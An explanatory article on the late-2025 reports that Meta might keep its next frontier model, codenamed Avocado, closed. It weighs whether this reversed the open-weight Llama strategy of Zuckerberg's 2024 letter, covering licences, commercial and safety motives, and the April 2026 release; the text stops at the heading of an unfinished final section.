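# Reports in late 2025 that Meta might keep its next frontier model closed

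## What the 2025 reports said about Meta's next model

On 9 December 2025, CNBC reported that Meta might keep its next leading AI model closed, so that outside developers could not download it as they had its earlier models. The next day, Bloomberg's *Inside Meta’s Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) gave a similar account and added that Meta could sell access to the model. Both outlets cited unnamed sources, and Engadget's *Meta is reportedly working on a new AI model called 'Avocado'* noted that each wrote only of what "could" happen.

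Meta's staff used the codename Avocado for the model. In April 2026, Meta released a model called Muse Spark, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网 later identified as Avocado, citing Business Insider (*Meta弃用“牛油果”“芒果”等AI模型水果代号*, 2026).

The reports drew attention because Meta had been the largest US company to give away its leading language models, the Llama family. Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, had publicly argued that this was the right way to build AI. Many observers therefore saw the news as a reversal, although Meta had said in July that its position was unchanged.

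### Open and closed models

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. The program converts a user's text into numbers, combines these with the weights through many multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The developer sets the weights through training, by having the model predict enormous amounts of text and adjusting the weights slightly after each batch to improve later predictions. Anyone with a copy of the finished weights can run the model on their own machines, train it further or remove its safeguards, and the original developer has no practical way to get the copy back.

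An open-weight model is one whose weights the public can download, under whatever licence. "Open source" is stricter. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition for software, reserves the term for systems that anyone may use, study, modify and share, and that come with enough information to do so. Llama does not meet this definition because Meta has not published the training data and its licence requires the very largest companies to ask for permission. The technology writer M.G. Siegler, in *Open Source AI was the Path Forward*, remarked that Llama was not really open source but "open weight", "as everyone is well aware by now".

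The owner of a closed, or proprietary, model keeps its weights private. People can use the model only through the owner's products or through an API, which lets developers send requests to the owner's servers, usually for a fee. Google and OpenAI kept their most capable models closed in 2025.

Meta and most of the press call any model with downloadable weights "open source." News stories often explain the term as publishing computer code, but code is only a small part of a model. CNBC and Bloomberg reported that Meta might keep Avocado's weights on its own servers.

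### Llama up to Behemoth

Meta released the first Llama in February 2023 to researchers who applied for it, and someone leaked the weights within days. Llama 2 followed in July with a licence that let most companies use it commercially. Fortune (2024) later described this step as a crucial crossroads for Meta and Zuckerberg. Fortune also judged that the Llama family had mostly caught up with closed rivals in speed and accuracy by the time the Llama 3 models came out in April and July 2024. That July, Zuckerberg published a long essay titled *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*.

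In April 2025 Meta published two Llama 4 models and announced a third, much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. The published models reportedly left developers unimpressed. By mid-May, Nusca (2025) was explaining why Meta had reportedly delayed Behemoth's release. On 30 June Zuckerberg moved the company's AI work into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to an internal memo reported by Fortune (2025). He put Alexandr Wang, the former chief executive of the data-labelling company Scale AI, in charge of it as Meta's first chief AI officer.

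### July 2025: a discussion about Behemoth

Two weeks later, on 14 July, Eli Tan of The New York Times reported that a small group of the new lab's top members, including Wang, had shown some interest in a closed model. The week before, they had "discussed abandoning" Behemoth to develop one. In the passage Siegler quotes, Tan cites "two people with knowledge of the matter".

Work on Behemoth had already stalled, but a few executives had only talked about a closed replacement. According to Analytics India Magazine's summary of the Times report, Meta had finished training Behemoth but held it back because it performed poorly in internal tests, and the teams working on it stopped running tests after Zuckerberg announced the new lab. Siegler thought a closed model might well be the right move for Meta, but he read the report as describing an argument in progress and not "a done deal".

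Siegler wrote that Kalley Huang of The Information, a technology news site, had backed up the Times report. In another post he quoted a press report from the same summer, also based on unnamed people, that Meta executives and some of the lab's prominent new hires had "considered skipping the release of Behemoth" in favour of a stronger proprietary model. The agreement between these accounts is some evidence that they are right, but the reporters may have been talking to some of the same people. Siegler also wondered whether one faction inside Meta was leaking the discussion to stop the change, though his only evidence was the pattern of the leaks. People who describe an unsettled decision to reporters often have a preference about the outcome, and readers cannot tell what an anonymous source's preference is.

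### December 2025: Avocado

The earlier reports described an idea, but by December they described a specific model with a codename and a rough date. Its team was TBD Lab, a small group inside Meta Superintelligence Labs.

People familiar with the matter told CNBC that Avocado was still in performance testing and that Meta now aimed to release it in the first quarter of 2026, according to eWeek's *‘Avocado’ Marks Meta’s Pivot From Open Source* (2025). Many people inside the company had expected it before the end of 2025, according to *Falling behind its rivals and facing internal tension* (Keegan, 2025). On openness, CNBC said only that Avocado could launch as a proprietary model, in which case outside developers would not get the weights.

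Meta disputed the reported delay. A spokesperson told CNBC that training was "going according to plan" and that there had been "no meaningful timing changes". The statement did not address whether the weights might stay private. The report of a delay and Meta's response could both be true, because employees may have expected a date that management never set, and "meaningful" leaves room for a slip of some weeks.

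Bloomberg's story, by Kurt Wagner and Riley Griffin, appeared the next day, and the Los Angeles Times printed it on 12 December as *Inside Meta's gamble on monetizable AI tech* (2025). The reporters cited an unspecified number of "people familiar with the matter" who would not speak publicly about internal plans. They were more certain about Meta's change of direction than about the release of Avocado. In their opening sentence, they stated without a hedge that Zuckerberg was "pivoting the company's focus" to a model that would bring in money. They attributed the claim about Avocado to their sources and wrote that it "may be launched as a 'closed' model", which "would mark" Meta's biggest departure so far from its open-source strategy.

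Charging for a model and withholding its weights are also separate choices. A company can publish a model's weights and still sell API access to it, and many customers will pay to avoid running it themselves. Keeping the weights private gives the company control over the price, because no other hosting company can offer the same model for less. Bloomberg's sources described a closed model that Meta could sell access to, but solid evidence that Meta wanted a paid product would not have shown whether it would release the weights.

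In July, the Times had reported that Wang's group had discussed abandoning Behemoth and developing a closed model. Bloomberg later reported that Zuckerberg had scrapped Behemoth "in pursuit of something new", according to a summary in Briefly's *Meta might charge for a future AI model*, but a closed model was still only a possibility.

The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported remarks by Wang about the coming models. According to Sun's (2025) account of the Journal's report, he spoke on Thursday 18 December at an internal question-and-answer session with Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer. Wang told staff that Avocado would focus on coding. A second model, Mango, would handle images and video. The Decoder's *Meta preps "Mango" and "Avocado" AI models for 2026* gave the first half of 2026 as the planned release for both. These reported remarks came from the executive in charge,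 so they are better evidence of purpose and timing than an unnamed person's account of the plans. The Decoder's article includes no comment from Wang on whether anyone outside Meta would get the weights. Sun, who discussed the Journal's report alongside those of CNBC and Bloomberg, still called the move away from open source a "potential shift".

The three reported release dates are roughly consistent. CNBC's first quarter and Bloomberg's "spring" overlap only in the last days of March, and the Journal's first half of the year covers both. The model came out in April, just after the period CNBC reported.

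### Rival models in the training

Wagner and Griffin also reported that the TBD group was using other companies' models to train Avocado, "distilling from" Google's Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. In distillation, a developer gives an existing model many prompts, collects its answers and trains a new model to produce similar ones. A developer who has the existing model's weights can also train the new model on the probabilities that the existing model assigns to every candidate word, which carry more information than the finished text.

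Gemma and gpt-oss are open-weight models, as are most versions of Qwen, so Meta could run them on its own machines without buying access from a competitor. *Meta's next AI model, 'Avocado,' signals shift to closed development*, a follow-up by Gao and Chen, wrongly listed "OpenAI's proprietary systems" among the sources. That would have been more serious, since OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its services' output to develop competing models. The follow-up did repeat Bloomberg's caveat that it was unclear which Qwen model Meta had used.

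The use of Qwen attracted the most comment. Gao and Chen noted that Alibaba had long been trying to catch up with Llama and that the roles now appeared to have switched. The Decoder, in *Meta is reportedly ditching open Llama models for Avocado*, considered the choice awkward given Zuckerberg's earlier warnings about Chinese censorship. All of them took the claim from Bloomberg, so it rests on one outlet's unnamed sources. The use of Qwen also has little bearing on how Meta would release the model, since a company can distil from open-weight models and then either publish the result or keep it private.

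### From "may" to "is ditching"

Other outlets, including Analytics India Magazine, eWeek and The Decoder, retold the reports within a day or so, often in firmer language. The clearest example is iPhone in Canada's *Meta Moves From Open-Source to Paid ‘Avocado’ AI* (2025).

| Original report | Original wording | Retold by | Wording there |
|---|---|---|---|
| The New York Times, 14 July | executives "discussed abandoning" Behemoth for a closed model | Analytics India Magazine | Meta "reportedly plans to abandon" it |
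| CNBC, 9 December | Avocado "could" be proprietary | eWeek | Meta is "betting heavily on a high-end, closed AI model" |
| Bloomberg, 10 December | Avocado "may be launched" closed | iPhone in Canada | Meta "is ditching" its open-source approach |
| Bloomberg, 10 December | the same | The Decoder | Meta is "reportedly ditching" open Llama models |

The sentence from Analytics India Magazine comes from a list of takeaways that the site had an AI system draft from the article. eWeek's article says halfway through that Avocado could launch as a closed model, but by the end it treats a closed Avocado as Meta's bet. Bloomberg's unhedged opening about a pivot probably encouraged some of this certainty, as did a headline about a "tilt" away from open source.

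Some outlets described a closed model as only a possibility. Investing.com accurately headed its summary of the Times report *Meta's superintelligence lab considers shift to closed AI model* (2025). Engadget's headline in December was that Avocado "might not be open source", and The Verge's, as Briefly reproduced it, was that Meta "might charge" for a future model. The Decoder had also become more cautious by early 2026, when it attributed the move away from Llama's open approach to "rumors" in an article about an internal Meta memo.

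The Times, CNBC and Bloomberg had not reported a final decision, although retellings such as iPhone in Canada's read as if Meta had made one. All three relied on unnamed people describing what Meta had discussed or might do, and no named executive had confirmed that the next model would be closed. No one reported a licence either, which for a downloadable model would have determined who could use it and for what. The reports also did not cover Meta's later models. A company can launch a model closed and publish the weights months later, or keep its best model private and give away smaller ones. In July, Siegler had guessed that Meta would end up doing the latter, but he cited no source inside the company.

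## The case that Meta was reversing its strategy

A closed Avocado would count as a reversal only if Meta had committed to releasing its frontier models openly. The best evidence that it had is Zuckerberg's letter "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward", published on 23 July 2024 alongside Llama 3.1. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes the newsletter Interconnects, later described the largest version of Llama 3.1, which had 405 billion weights, as the first open-weight model to compete with OpenAI's GPT-4 (Interconnects' *Llama 4* (2025)). So Meta was giving away its best model, and Zuckerberg defended this in the letter both as a principle and as good business.

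### The letter of July 2024

Zuckerberg began with Unix, an operating system that the large computer companies of the 1980s and 1990s sold in their own closed versions. Linux, a free alternative that anyone could modify, started out behind these versions but improved as more people worked on it and eventually displaced them. He expected AI to go the same way. He wrote that Llama 3 already competed with the best closed models and that he expected Llama to become the "most advanced in the industry" starting in 2025. CNBC's *From Llamas to Avocados* (2025) opened with that prediction.

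Zuckerberg argued to developers that having a model's weights gave them more control. With the weights, a company can train the model further on its own data and keep sensitive information on its own machines. It can also keep using a version that works, whereas the owner of a closed model can change the model, the price or the terms of use. He also said developers could run the largest Llama 3.1 model on their own machines for about half the cost of using GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model.

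He said Apple's rules for iPhone apps had limited what Meta could build, and he did not want Meta to depend on a rival's closed AI in the same way. To avoid that, Llama had to become a standard, with outside companies writing tools and designing chips for it, and they would do this only if they could use it freely. He thought Meta would lose little by releasing it, because competitors would soon have something as good. He also said that "selling access to AI models isn't our business model." Meta earns its money from advertising, so it would not lose paying customers by giving Llama away, as OpenAI or Google would if they gave away their models.

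Patrick Wendell, a co-founder of the data company Databricks, said Zuckerberg was giving the technology away partly to keep one or two companies from controlling all access to AI (Goldman, 2024, *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama*).

Zuckerberg argued that open models should be safer because many outsiders can examine them for faults. He also argued that large institutions running capable models could hold small-scale criminals in check. He opposed closing models to keep them from China because he thought a capable state would steal the weights anyway and closure would mostly hurt American universities and small companies.

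Other Meta executives had also argued for open models. On 10 December 2024, exactly a year before Bloomberg's story on Avocado, Manohar Paluri, a vice president of generative AI engineering, told a Fortune conference that it was "ridiculous" to imagine a world in which "we enclose AI and have an API for intelligence" (Hays, 2024, *The debate over open versus closed AI models is ‘ridiculous’*). He said progress over the coming decades "will only happen if we go the open route". Bloomberg's sources later said Meta was considering a closed model of its own, offered through an API.

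### Avocado measured against it

Anyone who accepted Meta's licence could download Llama 3.1. If Avocado were closed, outside developers would not get its weights and would lose most of what the letter had offered them. Their data would pass through Meta's servers, and Meta could alter or withdraw the model they had built on. They would be customers of a closed vendor, which Zuckerberg had advised against.

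The change in who pays is less clear-cut. In Bloomberg's account, the paying customers would have been those who bought access to the model, and people who use Meta's AI assistant inside WhatsApp or Instagram might still have paid nothing. Meta had also shown some commercial interest in Llama while still giving the weights away. In early 2025 The Information reported that Justin Osofsky, who had led Meta's sales to small and medium-sized businesses, was developing a "go-to-market strategy" for Llama.

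Even so, the sentence about Meta's business model was a premise in Zuckerberg's argument for releasing the weights. He had said that releasing them would not hurt Meta's revenue the way it would a closed provider's, because Meta did not sell access to its models. If Meta began selling access, then by his reasoning it would have a motive to keep the weights private.

As an example of modification, Goldman describes a law firm that trains a specialised version of Llama and owns the result. Companies that sell closed models often let customers adjust them through the API, but the adjusted version stays on the seller's servers and the seller decides which changes to allow. Outside researchers would also be unable to inspect a closed model's weights, a form of scrutiny that Zuckerberg had said made open models safer. He had already qualified that claim in July 2025, when he wrote that Meta must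 be "careful about what we choose to open source".

### The reported reasons

Meta released two Llama 4 models on 5 April 2025 and advertised a high score for one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a website where people vote for the better of the answers from two unnamed models. Meta had not published the version that earned the score. LMArena said Meta should have made clear that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The published Maverick ranked 32nd on the site by 12 April, although The Decoder (2025) cautioned that the gaps between models were often marginal and that some older systems placed above widely used newer ones. Meta blamed bugs for the mixed quality users reported, according to VentureBeat's *Meta defends Llama 4 release against reports of mixed quality*.

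Lambert thought the published models were quite good, but that Meta had done much of the damage by how it released them and had built them for the wrong people. Maverick has 400 billion weights but uses only 17 billion of them for each piece of text. This makes it economical to run for a company with large servers, but a hobbyist or university lab still needs enough memory to hold all 400 billion. Interconnects asked why Meta was designing models the way closed labs did when its audience was "open-source AI communities and businesses, not an API serving business". Eight months before the Avocado reports, Meta's models already suited a company selling access better than most of the people who downloaded them.

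Unnamed people told CNBC that the failure of Llama 4 was "a significant catalyst" in Zuckerberg's change of direction, and according to The Decoder's summary of the Bloomberg story, the open approach then lost support inside Meta. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until he left to found a company, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", as quoted in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. LeCun was in dispute with Meta's new leadership by then and said he had had almost no involvement with the language models since the first Llama. His account supports the claim that Zuckerberg sidelined the old team, but he did not say that Zuckerberg had turned against open weights.

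Under the letter's argument about standards, a bad model could give Meta a reason to close the next one. Meta was giving away an expensive product because it expected outsiders to build on it and improve it. If a bad model led them to move to other models, Meta would still bear the cost and get less in return. Poor quality alone would not be a reason to close the next model, since Meta could have made a better one and released that.

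In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to OpenAI's best at mathematics and coding. Unnamed sources told CNBC that some people at Meta were upset because R1 "incorporated pieces of Llama's architecture", and that this strengthened the view that Meta should change its strategy. A model's architecture is the arrangement of calculations that use its weights. Meta had described Llama's architecture in published papers, so keeping the weights private would not have hidden it. The complaint, as reported, is as much an argument for publishing less research as for closing models.

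DeepSeek did use Llama's weights, but to make models smaller than R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists six such models, which the company made by training existing ones on about 800,000 examples, many of them written by R1. Two of the six started from Llama models, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. Because these two learned from R1, they are no evidence that R1 itself contained anything of Llama's. Siegler described distilling Llama to make a better model only as something DeepSeek "may have done". Ideas also passed from DeepSeek to Meta. Lambert found Maverick's architecture "very similar" to that of DeepSeek's V3, the model underlying R1.

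However much DeepSeek took from Meta's open models, Zuckerberg had accepted that risk in his 2024 letter. He wrote that rivals would catch up quickly anyway and that closing models would not stop China from getting them. If anger over R1 did move Meta towards a closed model, the company no longer believed one of the letter's main arguments.

**New leaders.** Wagner and Griffin, citing unnamed people, reported that Alexandr Wang "is an advocate of closed models". The July reports said that some of the lab's other recruits leaned the same way, also without naming a source. The departures are easier to establish. Goldman recounts that when Meta's executives argued in 2023 over whether to release Llama 2, LeCun and Joelle Pineau, then the head of its AI research group, pressed for a wide release. Pineau announced that she was leaving just before Llama 4 came out, and LeCun announced his departure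 in November. By the December reports, Meta had lost or was losing two of the people who had done most to persuade Zuckerberg to open Llama, though he had made the final decision and was still in charge.

Executives who opposed releasing Llama 2 had asked how Meta could charge for a product that customers were used to getting free. The question became more pressing as spending grew. Meta publicly forecast capital expenditure of up to $40 billion for 2024, and by October 2025 its forecast for 2025 was $70 billion to $72 billion. It had also paid $14.3 billion in the deal that brought in Wang. Investors were uneasy, and analysts at KeyBanc Capital Markets wrote in November that Meta "now faces more questions around investment levels and ROI" (return on investment). Sun (2025) presents the change of strategy as a response to this pressure.

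Siegler wrote that Meta had apparently asked partners to contribute to the cost of Llama and found "no takers", since they could have the model for free. Selling access to a closed model would bring in money directly. But advertising still produced more than $160 billion a year and was growing by over 20%, so Meta could afford to keep giving models away. Investors' impatience explains why executives would look for new revenue, but only the unnamed sources connect that impatience to a decision about Avocado's weights.

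### Who called it a reversal

Most of those who saw a reversal in December described it as a possibility. Bloomberg said that launching Avocado as a closed model would be Meta's biggest departure yet, and eWeek wrote of "a potential U-turn". Engadget was firmer, calling even the pursuit of a closed model "a significant shift for Zuckerberg". It compared this with the 2024 letter and an interview from that year in which he swore at the idea of closed platforms.

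Siegler had made the case most bluntly in July 2025, when he wrote about the talks on replacing Behemoth. He said that if the new lab chose a closed model, it would be "a massive change in AI strategy" from the one in the letter. He dismissed Meta's statement that its position was unchanged as an attempt to rewrite the past, and compared it to the propaganda in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The New York Times report he was discussing had called such a move "a philosophical change at Meta as much as a technical one".

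Researchers and developers who work with open models wrote more about Llama's decline than about Avocado. Within days of the Llama 4 release, Lambert concluded that "Llama is no longer the open standard". Willison (2025) titled one section of *2025*, his review of the year in language models, "The year that Llama lost its way". In January 2026, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* that 2025 "saw the end of Llama". He said Meta was no longer updating or supporting the models, though they were still by far the most downloaded from any Western developer. These judgements show that Meta had lost its place among open developers, which could have happened without any change of policy. They support the claim of a reversal mainly because Meta was neglecting the Llama models while it worked on a successor that it might keep closed.

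### Whether one closed model ends a strategy

The main objection is that Meta could keep Avocado private and still publish other models. It had released dozens under the Llama name. In April 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Meta planned to release open versions of its coming models but keep some of the largest proprietary.

People who see a reversal can reply that Meta's open strategy applied to its best model. In the letter, Zuckerberg wrote that Llama would become the industry standard by being "consistently competitive, efficient, and open generation after generation". In a January 2025 passage quoted by Willison, he told investors that Llama 3 was meant to make open models competitive with closed ones and that "our goal for Llama 4 is to lead". CNBC described Avocado as a frontier model and Llama's successor, so it was the next generation in that series. If giving away smaller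 models is enough for an open strategy, then Google and OpenAI, which Zuckerberg was arguing against, had one too, since they gave away Gemma and gpt-oss alongside their closed models.

The reply is convincing if Meta is judged by the letter, but less so if it is judged by what developers needed. Lambert argued in April 2025 that the open standard "doesn't need to be the best overall model". Developers wanted a family of solid models in many sizes, and he thought Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with seven sizes from 0.5 billion to 72 billion weights, came closest. Meta could have served most of Llama's users with a family like that and kept Avocado closed, but it would still have given up Zuckerberg's aim of making the industry's most advanced model open.

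## The case that Meta's openness was always conditional

When reporters asked in July 2025 whether Meta might restrict access to its most advanced models, a spokesperson said its position on open source AI was "unchanged". According to the statement as Dataconomy printed it, Meta would keep releasing leading open models, but it had not released everything it had developed in the past and expected to keep training "a mix of open and closed models".

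Siegler thought this rewrote history. But Zuckerberg had publicly put conditions on openness more than a year earlier, before he published the letter that critics later held him to.

### The conditions Meta had stated

In April 2024 Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he favoured open source, but added, "I haven't committed to releasing every single thing that we do." He wanted to decide release by release, and would keep a model closed if he saw "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and thought it irresponsible to share. When Patel asked for an example, Zuckerberg did not give one, and said the question was which harmful behaviours Meta would be unable to mitigate once they appeared.

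Patel then asked whether Meta would still give away a model that had cost $10 billion to develop and was entirely safe. "As long as it's helping us then yeah," Zuckerberg replied. But he said that if the model became "more of the product itself", releasing it would lower the value of Meta's own product, and the decision would be "a trickier economic calculation". He did not think AI had reached that point.

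This is the best evidence for Meta's account, because Zuckerberg spoke 20 months before the Avocado reports, when he had no closed flagship to defend. Bloomberg also described Avocado as a model that customers pay to use, which is close to the exception he had in mind. But Meta decides whether to charge for a model, so it could meet this condition whenever it liked.

Elsewhere in the interview he gave listeners reason to expect openness to last. He said many investors assumed that open source "must just be the temporary time" before a company made its work proprietary. He compared them to people in the ancient world who saw peace only as a rest between attacks, and said they were failing to see a business model that "creates a lot of winners".

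Patel also wished that Meta would write down in advance which capabilities would stop a release. Zuckerberg called that a fair point, though he said Meta was concentrating on present harms such as fraud and violence. The following month Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of voluntary promises that companies made at a summit in Seoul, and in February 2025 Meta (2025) published its *Frontier AI Framework* to fulfil them. The framework covers cyberattacks, large-scale fraud, and chemical and biological weapons, and has three levels of risk:

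| Level | What the model would do | What Meta undertook to do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | give no significant help towards an attack | release it |
| High | give significant help, without making the attack possible by itself | withhold it until the risk falls to moderate |
| Critical | make possible an attack that would not happen without it | stop development if it cannot reduce the risk |

The Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, called Meta's admission that some models may be too dangerous to release "a refreshing concession" from a company that had campaigned hard for open models. It added that Meta had already promised in Seoul to set such limits.

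In the same document, Meta wrote that it intended "to continue to openly release models", and it listed no commercial grounds for withholding one. It also defined three kinds of release: use inside Meta and its own products, access for a limited set of trusted partners, and full release for open research and development. A paid API open to any developer does not clearly fit any of these. So in early 2025 Meta apparently had no public policy for selling access to a safe model, although it had one for keeping dangerous models private.

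### 30 July 2025

In Meta's memo *Personal Superintelligence*, Zuckerberg wrote that AI far beyond human ability was "now in sight" and that Meta wanted to give everyone their own. He said its benefits should spread as widely as possible, but that it would "raise novel safety concerns", so Meta would have to be rigorous about reducing the risks and careful about what it released openly. He did not specify a threshold or name any models. TechBriefly (2025) read the passage as a potential departure from Meta's approach with Llama.

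On a call with investors that afternoon, Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked Zuckerberg whether his thinking on open source had changed as Meta pursued superintelligence and "even greater returns" on its spending (Meta, 2025). Zuckerberg said it had not "particularly changed". He said Meta had always opened some models and kept others closed, and he expected it to remain a leader in open source.

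He then said that models were becoming so big that few outsiders could use them, and that Meta would have to "wrestle with" whether sharing them was useful or was "primarily helping competitors". He also raised safety, for which he referred to the morning's memo.

Zuckerberg's point about competitors was hard to reconcile with his earlier position. Engadget's *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?* compared it with his 2024 letter, in which he had written that opening a model did not give away a massive advantage. Engadget concluded that he seemed to be "laying the groundwork" for a much less open superintelligence. His point about size was also new. In 2024, he had told Patel that he expected cloud companies to do more of the hosting for customers as Meta's models grew. By July 2025, he was treating size as a possible reason to withhold a model.

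The claim that nothing had changed is only partly right. Zuckerberg had always reserved the right to keep a model private, for reasons of both safety and Meta's own interest. But in 2024 he played down the risk that open models would help rivals, and by mid-2025 he was citing that risk to investors as a reason for doubt about openness.

### What Meta had held back

The spokesperson was right that Meta had not released everything. In June 2023 Meta announced Voicebox, a model that could imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of audio. It published a paper about Voicebox but withheld the model and its code, citing the risk of misuse. In October 2024 it did much the same with Movie Gen, which makes video and sound from a written description. Neither was a Llama model or any other general-purpose language model.

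Meta trained Llama 2 in four sizes and released three of them in July 2023. It held back the version with 34 billion weights, explaining in the accompanying paper that it had not had enough time to test it for harmful behaviour. Although Meta gave a safety reason for withholding this model, it released the larger and more capable version, with 70 billion weights, on the same day.

From Llama 2 until the spring of 2025, Meta published the weights of the largest model in each generation. Behemoth was the first exception. The record therefore supports a narrower claim than Meta needed, that it had often kept specialised models private. It had no habit of withholding its best language model, as CNBC and Bloomberg said it might now do.

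A distinction Zuckerberg had drawn for Patel explains this record better than a general policy of mixing does. He said Meta does not publish Instagram's code because Instagram is its product, but gives away "low-level infrastructure", the tools and designs on which it builds products. Through 2024 he counted Llama as infrastructure. A defender of Meta could say that the rule had stayed the same and Avocado was moving into the product category, though the result for developers who relied on Llama would be the same either way.

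### The licence

Another argument starts from the word "open". If Llama was never open source, Meta could hardly abandon open source by closing Avocado.

The Open Source Initiative does not accept a licence that excludes particular people or kinds of use, and Meta's licence for Llama 2 excluded some of each. Any company whose services had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out needed separate permission from Meta. Fortune (2023) reported that the licence also barred anyone from using Llama 2 to improve other language models. Lambert, then at the AI company Hugging Face, told Fortune that Meta seemed to want some control over who used the model and for what. He still considered it far more open than other recent releases of leading language models. Meta relaxed the restriction on improving other models when it released Llama 3.1 in 2024.

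Zuckerberg gave a commercial reason for the size limit. He told Patel that Meta was not trying to keep the largest companies out, but if Microsoft or Amazon were going to resell the model, "we should have some revenue share on that". By then Meta had agreements with nearly all the major cloud providers. It was giving Llama away to most users while claiming a share of what the biggest hosts earned from it.

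Advocates of open source objected for years to Meta calling its models open source. Stefano Maffulli, who headed the Open Source Initiative, told Euronews (2024) that Meta's terms were "incompatible with the open source definition". Amanda Brock, chief executive of the industry body OpenUK, said the same of the Llama models in ITPro's *Meta faces new ‘open washing’ accusations with AI whitepaper*. The Decoder, citing The Economist, reported that Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation had warned that without a precise definition developers could find themselves "at the whim" of Zuckerberg's goodwill. Meta argued for a "spectrum of openness" in which each developer decides how to release its own models, The Decoder reported.

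The critics were right about the definition, and Surman's warning looks prescient. But the argument is a weak answer to the complaint about Avocado. Although readers who took "open source" literally had misunderstood what Meta was offering, people who only wanted the weights stood to lose what they had been getting.

### Openness as self-interest

A company gains when the things it has to buy or build get cheaper, and for Meta, an advertising business, AI models are one of those things. By releasing good models for free, Meta could push down the prices OpenAI and Google could charge for theirs. It could also encourage outsiders to find cheaper ways to run the kind of model Meta itself used.

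Zuckerberg told Patel that this had already worked with hardware. Meta had published the designs of its servers, network switches and data centres through its Open Compute Project. Other companies adopted them, suppliers made parts in larger volumes, and prices fell, saving Meta billions of dollars. He expected Meta to spend "tens, or a hundred billion dollars or more" on AI over time. If outside developers made that spending 10% more efficient, Meta would save $10 billion at the upper figure, as much as Patel's hypothetical model had cost to develop.

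Openness is worthwhile for Meta only if outsiders work on its models and it gives up little by sharing them. Fortune (2026) judged that Llama brought Meta influence over other developers while its rivals took in more revenue from selling access. By late 2025 even that influence was shrinking, and Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI were also publishing weights. Models would therefore keep getting cheaper whether or not Meta contributed, and Meta could benefit without giving away its own best work.

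This argument best explains why a company that had sincerely favoured openness in 2024 might stop a year later. Its weakness is that it would fit almost any decision. If Meta had released Avocado's weights, one could have said that openness was still helping the company. A promise to share models for as long as sharing helps Meta also gives outside developers little to plan around, because they cannot see how Meta judges whether it helps.

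It is harder to say when Meta's calculation changed. On the July earnings call, an analyst asked whether Meta might find outside uses for its growing computing capacity. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, answered that "we're not really thinking about external use cases". She also did not expect generative AI to be a meaningful source of revenue in 2025 or 2026. Selling access to a model means running it for outsiders on Meta's machines, so the plan Bloomberg described in December was either new since July or something executives had not been ready to discuss then.

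### Safety as a motive

Safety is a legitimate reason for a developer to keep weights private. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block a customer, or add a new filter as soon as someone gets around the old one. Once it publishes the weights, it can do none of this for copies that other people run. Users can make more copies and pass them on, and a later, safer version does not replace copies already on their machines.

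Anyone with the weights can also undo the safeguards. Late in training, developers usually teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a little more training can remove those refusals. When Patel raised this, Zuckerberg said "That's true" and agreed that people acting in bad faith would try. He replied that a single untrustworthy institution with far stronger AI than everyone else might be the greater danger, and that widely shared models would help defenders keep up. He was less sure that this held for biological weapons. In its 2025 framework, Meta still listed better ways of monitoring open models after release as a subject for future research.

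The worry was therefore older than Avocado, and Meta had not invented it to excuse a closed model. But it may not explain the reported plan. Under the framework, Meta compares the help a model gives an attacker with what people can already do using textbooks, the internet and "existing AI models". In 2025 Meta was trying to catch up with its rivals, and a model that only caught up would add little by that measure. The later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* lowered the critical threshold from a model that would "uniquely enable" an attack to one that would "substantially contribute" to it.

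Safety could still have been a reason to keep a model closed. Meta's evaluators consider how the company plans to release a model, and a model may be acceptable behind filters on Meta's servers but too dangerous as a download. Zuckerberg did not make that argument about any particular model in his July memo or on the call. He tied his concern to superintelligence, which he thought was coming but did not claim to have built.

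The unnamed sources who spoke to CNBC and Bloomberg in December gave competitive and commercial reasons: the failure of Llama 4, anger over DeepSeek's R1, and the prospect of a model that Meta could control and charge for. The difference may partly reflect the audience, since a public memo about superintelligence was a natural place to discuss danger, and an analyst who asks about returns is likely to hear about competitors. Zuckerberg himself cited both safety and competition on 30 July, so the evidence does not justify dismissing either as a pretext. It supports the competitive motive more strongly, because he raised it on the call and the unnamed sources independently described something similar.

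The two motives are also hard to separate by looking at what Meta did. Fortune (2025) noted that rivals can copy and adapt an openly released model. Criminals can do the same, because the owner no longer controls the copies, and keeping the weights private guards against both groups. A test result above Meta's own threshold would have been good evidence that safety decided the matter, as would internal records showing that Meta had wanted to publish the weights until its evaluators objected.

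## What Meta released in 2026

Avocado missed the first-quarter date CNBC had reported. According to The Next Web's *What we can learn from Avocado* (2026), a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Meta had postponed the release from March to May or June. The model had done worse than Google's Gemini and other rivals in internal tests of reasoning, coding and writing. Unnamed people also said that Meta's leaders had discussed temporarily licensing Gemini to run the company's AI products but had not decided anything.

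Meta released the model on 8 April, before the new date. If the account of the tests was right, Meta had no technical lead over Google to protect by keeping the weights private. It could still have wanted to charge for the model, or to stop smaller rivals from building on it.

Two days before the launch, Axios reported that Meta planned a mix of open and closed models. Its sources said the open versions would come "eventually", after Meta made sure they added no new safety risks. The sources also said Wang wanted developers to have an American model to build on. Axios thought Meta was hedging by opening enough to win over developers while staying closed where its biggest models gave it an advantage. Of all the reports based on unnamed sources, this one came closest to what Meta did over the next six months.

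### The closed launch

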